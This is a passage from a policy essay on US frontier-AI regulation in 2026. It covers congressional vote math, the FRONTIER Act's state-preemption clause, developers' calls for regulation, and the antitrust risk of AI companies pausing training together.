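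These numbers make hearings and bills much more likely, but a strict law still needs Republican votes. A president's veto stands unless two-thirds of each house votes to override it. If every member voted, the Democrats would need about 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate. Even without a veto, they would need four Republican senators to end a filibuster. All the bills in the table will lapse when the present Congress ends in early January, so their sponsors will have to reintroduce them. Thune and Cruz, who led the Senate talks, will lose their posts as majority leader and committee chairman.

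The president might sign a mild law. In March his administration published a legislative framework, and Owen Daniels of Georgetown University suggested that Democrats align their proposals with it. In the framework, the administration asks Congress to protect children, keep electricity costs down, respect intellectual property, prevent censorship and educate Americans about AI. A law limited to those aims would not require a developer to stop training a dangerous model.

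People close to the debate disagree about the odds of a federal law. Nat Purser, who promotes mandatory audits at the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, sees "real dealmaking potential" in the next Congress. At a panel on 1 December, Doug Fiefia, a Republican state legislator from Utah, doubted that Congress could pass a comprehensive law within a year. Alan Butler of the Electronic Privacy Information Center, which wants strong rules, did not expect one either. Keith (2026), in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*, reports that the industry's representative, Matt Schruers, expected some federal action but wasn't sure how comprehensive it would be.

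Developers therefore have more reason to fear a federal law in early December 2026 than they did in February, when Anthropic loosened its policy, though the threat remains uncertain. If that threat were the main thing restraining them, their promises should now be getting firmer. Anthropic says that it wants the industry to slow down together, and OpenAI has made its internal safeguards stricter, but neither has restored or adopted a firm promise to pause regardless of what competitors do.

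### The fight over state laws

States can still legislate while Congress argues, and the elections left Democrats with 30 governorships. State legislation may be the more immediate threat to developers. Fiefia plans to reintroduce a bill that would require AI companies to publish safety protocols and report incidents.

The federal government has worked to weaken the threat of state legislation. Fiefia's first bill passed a Utah House committee without dissent but died in the state Senate after the White House called it "unfixable" in a letter to the Senate's majority leader, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). In May 2026 Colorado replaced its AI Act with a weaker law based on notices, before any court had ruled on suits by xAI and the Justice Department. In July the Federal Trade Commission sought comments on a policy statement under which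 federal rules would override conflicting state AI laws. The Electronic Privacy Information Center replied that the agency lacked that authority, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

Only Congress can clearly settle the matter, so the preemption clause in the FRONTIER Act may be more important than its safety rules. As introduced, the bill would bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on developers concerning risk transparency, audits and incident reporting. The June draft would have stopped states from regulating the development of models for three years. In November Trahan proposed replacing the clause with a federal minimum, which would leave any more protective state law in force. Obernolte has not agreed to the change, and Trahan may go ahead without him.

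The industry wants one set of AI rules. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) cites an estimate by Schruers's trade association that overriding state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. Most of that is tax revenue the association expects from faster AI adoption, and the estimate rests on its own assumptions. The complaint about conflicting rules is more persuasive. Schruers points out that some states require websites to verify users' ages but restrict the data needed to do so.

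The preemption clause also determines how much threat of further legislation remains after a federal law passes. Under a federal ceiling, a developer that met the federal rules could drop every further precaution without worrying that California or New York would respond with stricter laws. A floor would leave states free to pass them. A mild federal law with a ceiling could therefore leave less voluntary restraint than no federal law would.

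### Developers who ask for rules

Some frontier developers have asked to be regulated. In the autumn, Altman and Amodei, who run OpenAI and Anthropic, called for a slowdown. In its August statement, Anthropic said that a company can put safety ahead of speed in its own decisions, but that slowing the whole field requires governments and companies to act together. It wanted a "lawful, verifiable, effective mechanism" for this as soon as possible. OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53 by requiring developers to monitor models for serious incidents during training and evaluation and to tighten their cybersecurity. It presented this as a step towards a "harmonized national standard".

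As the three-firm example showed, the threat of a law can't restrain a firm that wants that law. Whether these requests weaken the threat's effect on OpenAI and Anthropic therefore depends on which law the companies expect.

OpenAI asked for rules that it could easily meet. In its August statement, it said it already required monitoring for all RL training and evaluations that use tools, for models at least as capable as Sol, its flagship at the time. A statute would mainly burden competitors that did not yet require this, and OpenAI knew how expensive monitoring was. This resembles Lyon's account of firms using the state to raise their rivals' costs. But a company that sincerely wanted everyone to adopt a useful safeguard would ask for the same thing, so the request alone can't show which motive was stronger.

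The same company could welcome those rules and fear Sanders's ban, and this difference can decide whether it keeps a pause. In the three-firm example, a firm that resumed gained 6 but added 0.4 to the probability of a statute costing it 20, an expected loss of 8, so it kept the pause. Suppose instead that half of the added probability belongs to a mild federal law that is worth 5 to the firm because it overrides state laws. The expected loss falls to 0.2 × 20 − 0.2 × 5 = 3, so the firm resumes, even though Congress is just as likely to act as before.

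Critics suspect that the industry wants a mild law. In June, Fiefia and 202 other state lawmakers signed a letter warning that tech companies would almost certainly use the draft's preemption clause in court to strike down state measures. Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman who heads the campaign group Americans for Responsible Innovation, said that the draft turned the present floor for state laws into a federal ceiling. The suspicion is reasonable about the industry's trade association, which has opposed state bills one after another. It fits OpenAI less well, because OpenAI asked California for a stricter rule, which a company that wanted only to escape state rules would be unlikely to do. But the FRONTIER Act's original preemption clause might have blocked the rule OpenAI requested, as a new obligation on developers.

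The developers' response to Trahan's floor would be better evidence than their general statements. A company that supports it accepts that states may later be stricter than Congress, while one that supports federal rules only if they override state law is mostly asking for protection from legislation.

### The legal risk of pausing together

Anthropic wanted a mechanism that was "lawful" as well as verifiable. A single company can stop training whenever it likes, as OpenAI did, but competitors that agree to stop together may break the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust statute. Courts are particularly suspicious of agreements among competitors to limit output, which is why the broadcasters lost their limits on advertising time.

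A good motive may not protect a joint pause from antitrust law. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), engineers defended a ban on competitive bidding by arguing that low prices would lead to unsafe buildings. The Supreme Court refused to weigh that argument, because Congress had already chosen competition and only Congress could decide that safety required less of it. AI developers who argued that competition leads to unsafe models would be making much the same argument. The government could sue them, and customers who had lost money could sue for three times their damages.

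Antitrust law allows some cooperation. Competitors may lobby together for a law that would bind them all, and a 2015 statute protects them from antitrust liability when they share certain information about cyber threats. That statute, which the June draft in the House would have extended to 2035, does not cover an agreement about how fast to train models. Each developer can also announce the conditions under which it would pause, as Anthropic does in its current policy, provided that the announcements don't amount to an agreement.

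Under existing US law, then, a developer risks little by abandoning its own pause, but developers that keep a joint one risk a lawsuit. That uncertainty may discourage them even if a court would eventually accept a narrow, temporary agreement checked by an outside body. Congress could remove the risk with an exemption.

The administration might be able to protect companies that pause AI training together from antitrust suits without a new statute. The Defense Production Act lets the government sponsor voluntary agreements among competitors when national defence requires them, and gives companies a defence against antitrust suits for actions taken under those agreements. The attorney general must first find that a less anticompetitive agreement could not reasonably achieve the purpose. The government used this power in 2020 to let companies coordinate supplies of protective equipment during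 the pandemic. It is untested for a halt in AI training, and an administration that opposes slowing AI down would have to sponsor the agreement.
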